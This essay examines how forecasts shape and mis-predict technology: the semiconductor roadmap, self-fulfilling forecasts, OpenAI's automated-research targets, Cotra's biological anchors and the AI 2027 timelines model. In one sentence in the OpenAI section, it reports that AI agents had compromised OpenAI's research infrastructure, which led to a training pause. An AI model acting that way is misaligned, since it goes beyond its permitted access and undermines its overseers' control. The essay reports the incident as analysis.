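About 200 people attended the 1992 workshop. They divided the work among 11 technical groups and gave each main manufacturing step a share of the cost of processing a silicon wafer. Lithography, the printing of circuit patterns, got 35%. In 1994 the organisers updated the roadmap and again assumed that Moore's law would hold for 15 years, which they took to mean a fourfold increase in complexity every three years. Many experts doubted this, but they couldn't agree on how fast progress would slow, so the organisers kept the old rate, which gave every group the same dates to plan for.

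The roadmap affected decisions. SEMATECH adopted it as its strategic plan, and the American government used it to help set priorities for research funding. After the 1992 edition found that the industry was investing too little in design, testing and packaging, SEMATECH's board ordered new work in those areas. Spencer and Seidel, who both worked at SEMATECH, still called roadmaps "by definition, incorrect" as soon as they are written. They estimated that theirs cost about $1 million a year. Moore estimated in 1997 that the industry spent $20 to $30 billion a year on research and development, so even a small improvement in coordination would have repaid the cost.

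### How much the roadmap contributed

SEMATECH wanted a new generation of manufacturing technology, or "node", every two years instead of every three. Flamm (2009), in *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*, credits the roadmap with helping to achieve this. After the 0.25-micrometre node came early, the 1997 edition scheduled later nodes at two-year intervals.

Each node halves the area of a transistor. If the cost of processing a given area of silicon stays about the same, the cost per transistor falls 21% a year at the old pace of one node every three years, and 29% a year at the new pace of one every two. Flamm estimates that microprocessor prices, adjusted for quality, fell 40% a year from 1991 to 1995 and 62% a year from 1995 to 1999. The shorter cycle can explain only part of that change, so competition and better chip designs probably contributed a lot.

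Flamm also explains why the faster pace lasted. Companies repeatedly called for longer intervals between technology generations because new factories and research were expensive, but a company that slowed down alone risked losing customers to rivals that didn't. Competitors that agree on the timing of new technology may also attract antitrust scrutiny. An American law from the 1980s gave registered research consortia limited immunity, which allowed SEMATECH to coordinate the industry openly.

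The case for the roadmap's influence is good but incomplete. Flamm (2021) writes in *Measuring Moore's Law* that coordination "apparently" raised the tempo for over a decade. Intel was three years behind the makers of memory chips in manufacturing in 1991, and it moved to two-year intervals to catch up while the rest of the industry kept to three. The date of the general acceleration is also uncertain, since early roadmaps put it in 1995 and those after 2004 put it in 1998. Flamm himself helped devise the government policy that encouraged SEMATECH to admit foreign companies, and he later worked for SEMATECH as a consultant.

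*Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020) gives Intel a larger role. It argues that Moore designed his law partly as a tool for selling chips and beating competitors, and that he and his closest associates set up the roadmaps to control the industry's pace. This is compatible with Flamm's account. Intel needed its suppliers to keep up with its schedule, and a shared timetable was a way to get them to do so.

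### The end of the two-year cycle

According to Flamm, the two-year cycle ended in 2014, and Intel waited nearly five years for its next node. The industry released its last international roadmap in July 2016. HPCwire reported that the roadmap predicted ordinary transistor shrinking would become uneconomical in 2021 but maintained that Moore's law would continue for some time. Semiconductor Digest's *The Last Technology Roadmap* pointed out that only a few companies were still developing new manufacturing technologies by then.

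The slowdown came before the last roadmap, so the end of the roadmap can't have caused it. Coordination may have weakened earlier, since Flamm counts an incomplete 2012 edition as the last official one and says that Intel and others reportedly left around that time. But rising costs are a more convincing explanation. Intel's cost of processing a given area of silicon rose 2.5-fold between 2002 and 2014. In 2005, Intel had expected larger 450-millimetre wafers to bring the cost back down by its 2012 node, but nobody was using them yet in 2020.

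Some customers also stopped following the timetable. The cost of designing an advanced chip rose from under $30 million in 2004 to about $270 million in 2014. Nvidia and AMD skipped a whole generation of manufacturing technology and waited five years for the next one. Moore's prediction had fulfilled itself because companies lost money if they fell behind the pace it set, but for these two, keeping up was no longer worth the cost.

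The *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS™) 2020 Edition* (2020), published by the engineering association IEEE, continues the older series, which ran without a break from 1992 to 2015. The industry therefore had a published roadmap throughout the period when its two-year cycle ended. A shared timetable can help companies coordinate an investment, but it can't make an unprofitable one profitable.

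### Announcing a probability

A panelist in RAND's 1964 study objected that some of its predictions might come true, or fail to, because RAND had published them. Gordon and Helmer gave an example of each. A highly authoritative announcement that the economy was in excellent condition might make businesses more confident and so strengthen the economy. A similar announcement that the United States was about to lose the race to the Moon might lead the country to redouble its efforts.

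The objection seemed to make honest forecasting circular, since a forecaster would have to know the effect of a number before choosing it. Gordon and Helmer replied with a short piece of mathematics. Let $e$ be the probability of an event if nobody publishes a forecast, and let $f(x)$ be its probability after someone announces that the probability is $x$. If nobody reacts, $f(x)$ equals $e$ whatever the announcement. If people do react, the forecaster needs a number that is still correct after publication:

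$$f(x) = x$$

Suppose that $e$ is 0.3 and that announcements raise the probability according to $f(x) = 0.2 + 0.5x$. Then

$$x = 0.2 + 0.5x \quad\Rightarrow\quad 0.5x = 0.2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = 0.4$$

In this example, publishing a forecast of 30%, which was correct beforehand, raises the true probability to 35%. Publishing 35% would raise it to 37.5%. Each further revision halves the remaining error, so the forecasts approach 40%, the only figure that stays accurate once published. Publishing 40% also makes the event ten percentage points more likely than publishing nothing, so the forecaster can't publish an accurate forecast without influencing the outcome.

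Gordon and Helmer said that at least one consistent forecast exists if announcements are self-fulfilling, and exactly one if they are self-defeating. A graph of $f$ starts at or above zero on the left and ends at or below one on the right, so an unbroken curve must cross the diagonal $f(x) = x$, where the forecast is consistent. If announcements are self-defeating, the curve falls and can cross the diagonal only once. Gordon and Helmer later learned that Herbert Simon had treated the problem in more detail in 1954, for election predictions.

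When a forecast prompts action that makes it less likely to come true, an accurate forecast is guaranteed to exist only if the true chance changes without jumps as the announced chance changes. If a government starts a crash programme whenever forecasters put the chance of losing a race at 50% or more, and the programme cuts that chance from 80% to 20%, no forecast can be accurate. The true chance is 80% after any forecast below 50% and 20% after any forecast of 50% or more.

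When forecasts are self-fulfilling, more than one can be consistent with its own effects. Suppose suppliers will invest in a new machine only if forecasters give it at least a 50% chance of arriving on time. The machine has a 90% chance if they invest and a 10% chance if they don't. Forecasts of 10% and 90% would both be accurate, so the forecaster's choice between them determines whether suppliers invest. The choice between two-year and three-year chip cycles may have been similar, since companies that all planned for either one had reason to keep to it. Gordon and Helmer admitted that a respondent could become a "would-be manipulator" of the future, but their equation doesn't determine which consistent forecast such a person should choose.

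A forecaster also has to know $f$, but usually can't measure it, because nobody can rerun the same year with a different announcement. If the reaction in the first example is stronger than expected, so that $f(x) = 0.2 + 0.7x$, announcing 40% makes the true probability 48%. The consistent forecast would have been about 67%.

Gordon and Helmer emphatically rejected the idea that publishing their own results might change history. Three years later, in *Prospects of Technological Progress*, a paper for a Tokyo conference, Helmer (1967) wrote that the main purpose of long-range forecasts was to inform decision-makers. He thought planning could considerably influence which future came about, even though people had only marginal control. If planners use forecasts this way, some forecasts must change the outcomes they predict.

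Many other forecasts will not affect their own outcome. In the same paper, Helmer called a permanent colony on the Moon by 2000 virtually certain. A confident forecast has little effect unless some of its readers have both the means and a reason to act on it.

### OpenAI's dates for automated research

OpenAI has the means to act on its own forecasts. *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) reported that Altman, the company's chief executive, hosted a livestream in October 2025 about its plans for an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028. The Information treated these dates as a forecast, calling them a "very specific prediction". TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'* treated them as a target, describing the project as on schedule when OpenAI announced in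 September 2026 that it had met the first date.

OpenAI's dates are closer to targets than to a roadmap in Garcia's sense, because the company has published milestones without alternative technologies or a common research path, and it hasn't bound anyone else to them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company has reached its goal for the intern "according to our measurements" and is making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes the automated researcher as a system that could set its own research questions.

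There is some evidence that the dates influence decisions inside OpenAI. AI Productivity's *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern*, citing MIT Technology Review, reported that the company had redirected its research operation towards the goal. If this second-hand account is correct, the change makes OpenAI more likely to meet its date.

Whether OpenAI met the first date depends on the definition of an intern. OpenAI defines it as a system that works under human direction on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled person several days. AI Productivity had described the promised system in more demanding terms, as one that runs experiments autonomously and makes small scientific discoveries. OpenAI reports that people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. That fits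 OpenAI's definition but would be a poor result for an autonomous researcher.

OpenAI also reports that its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly points out that this measures how much work the company hands to agents, and doesn't mean they could replace three researchers. OpenAI itself chose the milestone, collected the data and judged the result. Chipmakers have had a similar problem with the names of their nodes. According to Flamm, many in the industry believed a rival's "10-nanometre" technology was only half a generation ahead of Intel's previous technology.

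Forecasters can still learn something from a company's target, because its staff have seen unreleased models and know their own budget. How much they learn depends on whether the company would have announced the same date anyway. Suppose a forecaster gives OpenAI a 30% chance of building the automated researcher by March 2028. If OpenAI would announce that date 90% of the time when it was going to succeed and 60% of the time when it wasn't, the announcement should raise the forecaster's estimate to

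$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.6} \approx 39\%$$

An ambitious company has reasons to name early dates, such as attracting staff and investors, so 60% may be too low. A higher figure would make the announcement weaker evidence.

OpenAI may also miss the date on purpose. It says it will slow or stop development if it can't make a system safe enough. In the summer of 2026, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Further restrictions in August cut the computing power allotted to its Astra-class models by 59% in a week, though researchers offset about 85% of the cut by moving computing power to other models. If a pause like this delayed the automated researcher beyond March 2028, the missed date wouldn't show that the target was technically out of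 reach. Forecasters can make this distinction clear by giving separate probabilities that OpenAI will be able to build the system and that it will choose to.

### Counting announced data centres

Projections of training compute have the same problem when forecasters count data centres that companies have announced but not yet built. These data centres are targets, so a projection for 2029 that includes their full capacity is partly based on what companies hope to build.

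Discounting each announcement for the chance of delay only partly solves this. Suppose companies announce ten data centres of equal size, and each has an 80% chance of opening on time. The expected number opening on time is eight. If the delays are independent, there is a less than 1% chance that fewer than five will open on time. But if all ten depend on investors continuing to believe that AI will be very profitable, there could be a 20% chance that none opens on time. The expected number is still eight, so a forecaster who reports only that number will leave out the larger risk of widespread delay.

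Forecasts of compute growth can also become circular. A developer may order a data centre because it expects AI to keep improving with more compute. A forecaster then counts the order as evidence that compute will keep growing, and the next developer uses the forecast to justify another order. As with the supplier's machine, expectations may prove self-fulfilling whether everyone builds or nobody does. A forecast based on the orders will look accurate until confidence falls.

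A forecaster can reduce the problem by counting delivered chips and sites under construction separately from announcements. Comparing past announcements with what companies opened, and when, would be a better way to decide how much to discount new ones than guessing. That record would come mostly from years when money was plentiful, though.

### Whether AI forecasts change the pace of AI

People who think published forecasts speed up AI can point to the chip industry. Rival companies used Moore's curve to see where they needed to be, and later none dared to slow down alone. A steep chart of AI progress could have the same effect on developers and investors. A warning could also speed up development if a government reads it as a sign that another country is about to win, as in Gordon and Helmer's example of the Moon race.

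Others expect forecasts to slow AI development, because a government that believes dangerous systems are close has a reason to regulate them early. Similarly, OpenAI says it publishes its data on automated research because the public needs the information to debate how AI should develop. A scenario such as *AI 2027* could both slow AI development and speed it up if it persuaded one reader to support regulation and another to invest.

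The documented influence is much narrower than either argument implies. The British government has drawn on Epoch AI's work, but that doesn't show that the work sped up or slowed down AI. OpenAI used Epoch AI's classification of research tasks to sort the work its agents do, so a forecasting group has at least affected how a leading developer measures itself. The slowdown that OpenAI documents in most detail, its pause in the summer of 2026, followed a security incident rather than a forecast.

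Outside forecasts probably affect investors and officials more than developers, who see their own test results first. This is hard to check, because a strong new model can lead forecasters to shorten their timelines and investors to spend more in the same month, even if the investors never read the forecasts. Internal documents would be better evidence than timing. Historians can trace the chip roadmap's influence because SEMATECH built its plans and programmes around it.

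Corrections offer another way to test whether published figures affect people's decisions. In 2026, for example, METR corrected its fitting procedure, which lowered some time horizon estimates although the models hadn't changed. If investors or officials changed their plans after a correction like that, they must have been responding to the published number.

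## How one wrong assumption can outweigh the method

METR's 2026 correction to its fitting procedure lowered its recent time horizon estimates by the equivalent of little more than a month of progress at the current pace. By contrast, correcting one input to a well-known 2020 AI forecast moves its predicted date about nine years earlier. The forecaster had said that she spent less time on that input than on any other.

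The political scientist William Ascher found a similar weakness in Cold War forecasts. His work offers a way to examine what went wrong in 2020 and whether today's forecasters would catch the same mistake sooner.

### Ascher's study of old forecasts

In *Forecasting*, Ascher (1978) examined fifty years of expert forecasts of national trends in population, the economy, energy, transport and technology. Large errors were common, and forecasters had improved little over the decades. His best-known conclusion is that accuracy depended mostly on a forecast's core assumptions (the inputs and structural choices that largely determine its result) and much less on the choice of technique.

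A forecasting technique only works out what follows from its assumptions. Suppose a planner in 1970 assumes that electricity demand will keep doubling every ten years. Extending the trend with a ruler on logarithmic paper gives eight times as much demand by 2000. An economic model with hundreds of equations will give much the same answer if it uses the same assumption, and both forecasts will fail if demand grows more slowly.

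In *What Can History Teach Us?*, Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002) compared American energy forecasts from the 1970s with actual use in 2000, which was lower than almost every forecaster had thought plausible. Many forecasters had assumed that energy use would keep its historical relation to economic growth, but that relation broke down after the 1973 oil embargo, when efficiency became important. The paper found no evidence that complex models forecast any better than simple ones.

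They also describe a study by the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis that took several years and cost millions of dollars. Will Keepin, a visiting scholar, used a hand calculator to reproduce its results almost exactly from some of its key input assumptions. The elaborate model had therefore added very little to those assumptions, though this doesn't show that they were wrong. Ascher later wrote that complex models were useful for tracing how the parts of a system affect one another, but he expected their accuracy to remain unremarkable.

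Economists have since tried to measure how much assumptions matter. Engelke, Heinisch and Schult (2019) collected annual forecasts of German GDP and the assumptions behind them. More than 75% of the squared errors in the forecasts moved together with squared errors in the assumptions. But perfect assumptions would have reduced the typical error only from 1.52% to 1.13%, which removes about 45% of the squared error. A follow-up paper, *Assumption Errors and Forecast Accuracy* (Heinisch, Scaramella and Schult, 2025), found that standard regression understates the influence of assumptions, particularly those about world trade, while the effect of oil prices remained unclear.

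The German evidence therefore supports a milder version of Ascher's conclusion. But it comes from short-term forecasts, and an assumption has more time to go wrong in a thirty-year forecast. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, could name only a few accuracy studies that dealt with technology at all, including Ascher's.

### Stale, thin and contestable assumptions

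Ascher called it "assumption drag" when forecasters keep using an assumption after the data have contradicted it. *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl, 2013) gives this as the best explanation for a run of bad road forecasts in Denmark. The oil crises of 1973 and 1979, together with falling real wages, reduced Danish traffic for the first time in decades. Forecasters recalibrated their models as though the decline would last. Traffic boomed again in the 1980s, and within about ten years the inaccuracy of the forecasts rose from 3% to 55%.

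The Danish forecasters adopted their bad assumption in response to a recent change, then kept it too long. Anyone who replaces a long-run trend with the latest two years of data runs the same risk.

Assumption drag is one of four reasons that Light (1985), in *Social Security and the Politics of Assumptions*, gives for inaccurate forecasts of the American pension system. The others are the social and economic environment, technique and politics. Flyvbjerg's rail data suggest how politics can distort a forecast. Forecasters overestimated passenger numbers on more than nine out of ten rail projects, by an average of 106%. Honest uncertainty would have produced some large underestimates too, as it did for roads. Railway promoters have a reason to inflate forecasts, because high numbers help to get a line approved.

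An assumption can also be wrong without being stale or dishonest. The forecaster may have adopted it on very little evidence, with nothing yet to contradict it, or may have had good evidence that fit several models and chosen between them by judgment. It helps to know which problem an assumption has. Anyone who checks new data can spot a stale assumption. A thinly researched one needs more research, or a much wider range until that research is done. Where several models fit the data, the forecaster can only show how much the answer changes between them.

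### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, who then worked for the philanthropic organisation now called Coefficient Giving, published a report on when AI might match the full range of human abilities. It is known as the biological anchors report because it used biology to estimate how much computation such an AI would need. Her central estimate was that this AI would arrive in the 2050s.

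Cotra first had to estimate how much computation training the AI would take. Nobody knew this, so she took a weighted average of several guesses, the anchors. For some, she started with the computing power of the human brain and varied the length of the tasks the AI would have to learn, from seconds to years. For another, she added up the computation in the brains of all animals over the course of evolution.

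She then needed the growth of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Dividing the distance by the speed gives the waiting time:

$$T = \frac{\log_{10}(C_{\text{needed}} / C_{\text{today}})}{\log_{10} g}$$

Here $C$ is effective compute and $g$ is the factor by which it multiplies each year. OpenAI's GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about $10^{23}$ operations to train. The plausible anchors were roughly twelve orders of magnitude higher.

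*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, looks at how the inputs have held up. It relies on a report card that John Crox published in 2025, using Epoch AI's data. Crox was grading a 2023 update of the model by Tom Davidson, who had added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year. Crox put the real figure at about 10.7-fold. Over twelve orders of magnitude,

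$$\frac{12}{\log_{10} 3.6} \approx 22 \text{ years}, \qquad \frac{12}{\log_{10} 10.7} \approx 12 \text{ years}$$

which means 2042 or 2032, counting from 2020. The first date is about a decade earlier than Cotra's own, because this sum leaves out parts of her model. She expected spending to grow more slowly once it had become large relative to the economy, and some of her anchors required far more than twelve orders of magnitude.

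Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. Crox happens to report the same growth for training compute alone. Better algorithms then multiplied that figure by about 3.0 a year, while Cotra and Davidson had expected about 1.3. If their 3.6 included the factor of 1.3 for algorithms, they expected training compute itself to grow about 2.8-fold a year. We can then correct the inputs one at a time.

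| Inputs | Training compute | Algorithms | Effective compute | Years to grow $10^{12}$-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 2.8× | 1.3× | 3.6× | 22 |
| With the algorithmic rate in Cotra's main source | 2.8× | 1.7× | 4.7× | 18 |
| With the later estimate for algorithms | 2.8× | 3.0× | 8.3× | 13 |
| With both corrected | 3.6× | 3.0× | 10.7× | 12 |

Nine of the ten years come from algorithms. The anchors attracted much of the criticism because they seemed so strange, but they mattered far less. If the required computation were ten times larger, the date would be less than two years later at the expected growth rate and about one year later at the measured rate. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, keeping only the most plausible anchor barely changes the result.

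### Drag or thin evidence

Cotra had warned readers about this input. "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends", she wrote, adding that she had thought about it the least of the model's four main components. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained six image-recognition models dating from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012. The computation needed halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 1.7-fold a year.

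She then assumed slower progress than that. She reasoned that researchers could optimise directly for a narrow, well-defined test such as image recognition, but nobody could yet optimise for an AI that didn't exist. The argument was sensible, and she told readers that some of them would want to adjust the number the other way. Her adjustment accounts for about four of the nine years, and the study itself accounts for the other five. Later research found that the measured pace of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy tasks and hard ones, and matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already found the simplest improvements.

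This wasn't assumption drag, at least in 2020. No data had contradicted the slow rate, because hardly anyone had collected any. Cotra also revised her conclusion, moving her own median to 2040 by 2022.

Davidson's 2023 update is a better candidate. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, had two more years of data than Cotra and had already argued that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed. Davidson revised the structure of the model but kept a similarly slow rate of algorithmic improvement. Someone comparing the two forecasts could have taken their agreement on this rate as confirmation, when both contained the same error. Ascher warns in *Forecasting for Environmental Decision Making* that forecasters often share data, methods and outlook, so agreement between their models doesn't make the models reliable.

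Anyone can already check the forecast's growth rate, but not yet its date. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that Davidson's model gives 2030 once Crox puts in the new numbers, and treats this as a success because it matches what many people in the field now expect. That agreement doesn't show that the date is right, and current opinion is divided. In 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel still said 2050, though for a demanding definition of AGI. Even if the true date turned out to be 2050, Cotra's rate for algorithms would still have been wrong, and some other error would have cancelled it.

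### The curve in the AI 2027 model

The timelines forecast published alongside *AI 2027* depends on a choice of model that is open to dispute. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic built the model to estimate when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's coding work 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. The simpler of its two versions extrapolates METR's time horizons until they reach the length each forecaster thought sufficient. It uses the horizon at 80% success, which was about 15 minutes in early 2025, and assumes the first doubling takes 4.5 months.

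Lifland and Jurkovic each gave about 40% probability to ordinary exponential growth and about 40% to "superexponential" growth, in which every doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The second doubling then takes 4.1 months, the third 3.6, and so on. With $T_0$ for the first doubling time and $r = 0.9$, the time needed for $n$ doublings is

$$T_0 + T_0 r + \dots + T_0 r^{n-1} = T_0\,\frac{1 - r^n}{1 - r}$$

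As $n$ grows, $r^n$ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches $4.5 / 0.1 = 45$ months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite before the end of 2028. This limit doesn't depend on the starting horizon or on how long a horizon a superhuman coder needs.

Jurkovic thought a horizon of six working weeks would be enough, while Lifland thought the horizon would need to be ten years. The table shows the time to reach each threshold at different rates of acceleration, assuming a 167-hour working month and ignoring any speed-up from AI doing AI research.

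| Each doubling is shorter by | Months to a six-week horizon | Months to a ten-year horizon | Months to an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (exponential) | 45 | 73 | never |
| 5% | 36 | 51 | 90 |
| 10% (the model's value) | 29 | 37 | 45 |
| 15% | 24 | 28 | 30 |

The two thresholds differ by a factor of 80. That difference shifts the forecast by more than two years on the exponential curve, but by about eight months at 10% acceleration. The forecast therefore depends largely on the shape of the curve rather than on the threshold the forecasters disagreed about. Yet the first version of the model fixed the acceleration at exactly 10%, while drawing many less important inputs from probability distributions.

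In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique centred on this curve. One reader had changed the starting horizon in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in mid-2026. But the median moved to 2035, because the exponential runs do depend on the starting point.

Titotal also examined the reasons for expecting acceleration. One was that companies had begun to release models sooner after finishing them. GPT-4 was reportedly released seven months after it was finished, and Grok 3 after about one. But if the older models were finished long before their release, more time passed between old and new models than the release dates suggest, and progress was slower than it looks. The argument therefore supported slower progress rather than acceleration, and Lifland agreed to remove it.

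A better reason is that each doubling of task length may require fewer new skills than the last. Going from one-month to two-month tasks could be easier than going from one-day to two-day tasks, and Cotra has similarly suggested that large projects break down into smaller ones. Titotal doubted that the later doublings would be easier, because AI models learn from examples and there are far more tutorials for a week's work than for a year's. Neither side had measurements of how difficulty grows with task length.

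The past data couldn't settle the question either. METR had published 11 data points, and titotal fitted two accelerating curves to them, each with three adjustable parameters. Both fitted closely, but by 2030 one gave a time horizon of a few months and the other had already reached infinity.

In the twenty months from the model's starting point to November 2026, a 15-minute horizon would grow to about five and a half hours if it doubled every 4.5 months, or to about 12 hours if each doubling took 10% less time than the last. METR's latest figure of up to 27 hours is for 50% success. Horizons at 80% have usually been four to six times shorter, which gives roughly 4.5 to 7 hours, closer to the steady curve. But METR's tasks have become harder, and its doubling time of 3.6 months is shorter than the 4.5 months the model starts with. The comparison doesn't clearly support an accelerating curve,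 but it doesn't rule one out.

### The reply and the revised model

Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that titotal had found real mistakes, and they paid a $500 bounty for them. But they rejected the larger conclusion, saying that superhuman coders by 2027 remained a serious possibility and that their model was still the best available. They first wrote that the criticism wouldn't move their median much, but later revised this to say it plausibly would.

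They also preferred the second version of the model, in which the disputed curve plays a smaller part. This version starts from the date when AI matches the best human experts on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks, and then adds estimates for the remaining gaps between good test results and a superhuman coder. The write-up showed an S-curve fitted to the RE-Bench scores, but Titotal found that the simulation never used it. Each forecaster had instead entered a personal estimate of the date, which Lifland described as informed by the fit. Lifland's estimate ranged from September 2025 to January 2031, while the fitted curve gave early 2026 to early 2027.

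Lifland and titotal also had a more basic disagreement about what such a model is for. Lifland wanted to include a best guess for every factor that matters, since leaving one out amounts to assuming that it has no effect. Titotal thought that with so little data, each extra parameter made it easier to arrive at the expected answer without noticing. The energy forecasts support titotal's view, and so does Ascher, who writes that complex models with poorly understood factors can add error and also make the uncertainty harder to judge. But a commenter on the critique reasonably asked what people should use to plan if they shouldn't use this model. Titotal had advised looking for plans that would work under very different futures, which helps a government more than someone who has to decide this year whether to change careers.

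Lifland had been revising the model before the critique appeared. The new version, made public in June 2025, put a range around the rate of acceleration and showed how the results changed under different assumptions. It made his estimates about two years later, and his preferred version gave a median of 2030 for a superhuman coder. He also raised the chance that growth would eventually become superexponential to about 90%, with the acceleration often starting later. Titotal welcomed the range but saw no better evidence for the shape of the curve. Many of the new equations had no published explanation at that point.

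### The remedies in use

Craig and his co-authors said a forecast's documentation should let a competent analyst recreate the forecast. Today's forecasters come much closer to this than most of their predecessors did. Crox could replace Davidson's inputs because Davidson had published them, and titotal could rebuild most of the AI 2027 model from its code. The write-up alone wouldn't have been enough, since it gave almost no equations and presented a curve fit that the simulation didn't use. When titotal asked about a widely shared graph of the "AI 2027 prediction", Lifland confirmed that it didn't come from the model.

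Sensitivity analysis, which means changing an input to see how far the result moves, is also common now, but it is easy to test only values that barely change the result. For RE-Bench, the AI 2027 forecasters had to choose the highest score AI could ever reach. They tried ceilings from 1.75 to 2.25 and reported that the choice hardly mattered. But they were forecasting when AI would score 1.5, and every ceiling they tried was above that. With a ceiling of 1.4, their forecast would have been that AI never reaches 1.5.

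Cotra let readers change her inputs, and a reader who raised the rate of algorithmic progress would have seen the forecast date move by years. The blogger nostalgebraist noticed from the text that the forecast might depend on one or two weakly supported numbers. He focused mainly on Moore's law and mentioned algorithmic progress only briefly.

Hobbhahn proposed replacing single values with distributions. Cotra had used a distribution for the amount of computation required, but fixed values for how fast algorithms and chip prices would improve, and her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the ones many forecasters now expect. Distributions for those rates would have helped, though perhaps not enough. Her sources put the halving time for algorithms anywhere from 13 to 36 months. Even 13 months is only a 1.9-fold gain a year, which takes about 17 years to cover the twelve orders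 of magnitude. To include the 3.0-fold rate, she would have needed a range wider than anything in the literature she had read, which is uncomfortable to defend but reasonable when that literature consists of two papers.

Outside review depends on what the reviewers read. Hundreds of people commented on drafts of *AI 2027*, but the team spent perhaps 5% as much effort on the timelines model as on the story, and Lifland recalled that almost none of the people with access to the model's write-up looked at it. The team did consult professional forecasters, but mainly asked them for their own values for the inputs, and none of them raised titotal's objections. In Cotra's report too, the input that moved the date most had received the least attention. Asking one reviewer to attack the most influential input might be more useful than sending the whole document to a hundred reviewers.

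Testing a model against the past can reveal some of these faults. Titotal ran the AI 2027 model backwards and found it implied that help from AI tools made AI progress about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, although Jurkovic's own estimate of that help was 3% to 30%. Ascher points out that passing such a test is much less informative than failing one, because forecasters usually choose their inputs to match the past, and the inputs may change.

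### Errors in both directions

The errors in these forecasts had no common direction, so a reader can't simply adjust for them, as one could with the inflated rail forecasts. Corrections to *AI 2027* mostly pushed its dates later, which fits the hype that people who distrust AI forecasts often suspect. Cotra's mistake made progress look slower than it was, and her smaller errors happened to do the same. The Danish traffic forecasts were also too low, while the American energy forecasts were too high.

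Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had argued that Cotra's dates were too late for a different reason. He thought that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones before then. So far they haven't needed a wholly new approach, because the existing one improved faster than she assumed. The report's inputs were guesses, but that gave readers in 2020 no grounds for expecting AI later than the forecast dates.

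## Scenarios, predictions and checking them afterwards

The timelines model behind *AI 2027* produces a range of dates, but most readers encountered the forecast as a story in which particular events happen in particular months. A story is harder to check than a trend line because the reader first has to know how likely its writers thought it was.

### The most likely future may be unlikely

Herman Kahn, known for his work as a nuclear strategist at RAND, co-founded the Hudson Institute in 1961 and later turned to long-range forecasting. In 1967 he and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*. Much of the book consists of "surprise-free projections", which extend current trends as carefully as existing knowledge allows. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, quotes their warning that such a projection could be "'most probable' and still be quite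 improbable".

Suppose a scenario contains ten developments, each 80% likely and independent of the others. The chance that all ten happen is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%. A rival scenario that differs in just one development has a chance of $0.8^9 \times 0.2$, which is under 3%. The first scenario is four times as likely as any such rival, but there is still about an 89% chance that it gets at least one development wrong.

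*AI 2027* contains far more than ten developments. A fictional company called OpenBrain automates much of its coding in 2026 and its AI research in 2027, while China nationalises its AI research and steals one of OpenBrain's models. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that a vaguer story would have been more likely to come true, but he thought it was still worth giving specific hypotheses, even unlikely ones.

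Kahn was unclear about whether he was predicting anything. In an essay on his method, he wrote that nobody should use a scenario as a predictive device, but on the same page he called plausibility a great virtue in a scenario. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) state in *AI 2027* that their goal is predictive accuracy. It is therefore fair to check their scenario against events, as long as the check takes into account which year they thought most likely and how likely they thought it was.

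In November 2025 they added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely single year for AGI, and that their medians were somewhat later. The two can differ a lot when a forecast has a long tail of late dates, as in this invented example:

| Year AGI arrives | Chance | Chance by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 20% | 30% |
| 2028 | 15% | 45% |
| 2029 | 10% | 55% |
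| 2030 | 8% | 63% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% | 83% |
| Later or never | 17% | 100% |

A forecaster might think 2027 is the most likely year for AGI to arrive, but have a median of 2029 and see a 70% chance that it won't have arrived by the end of 2027. That forecaster could honestly write a story in which AGI arrives in 2027 while expecting it to arrive later.

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) criticizes the Guardian, the Independent and others for comparing the old most likely year with newer figures of a different kind. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 when the scenario came out and December 2030 the following January, a delay of about two and a half years. Starting from 2027 instead would have added another year to the delay. The project admits that it hadn't reported its medians very prominently, and the year in the scenario's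 title probably added to the confusion.

### A hundred innovations by 2000

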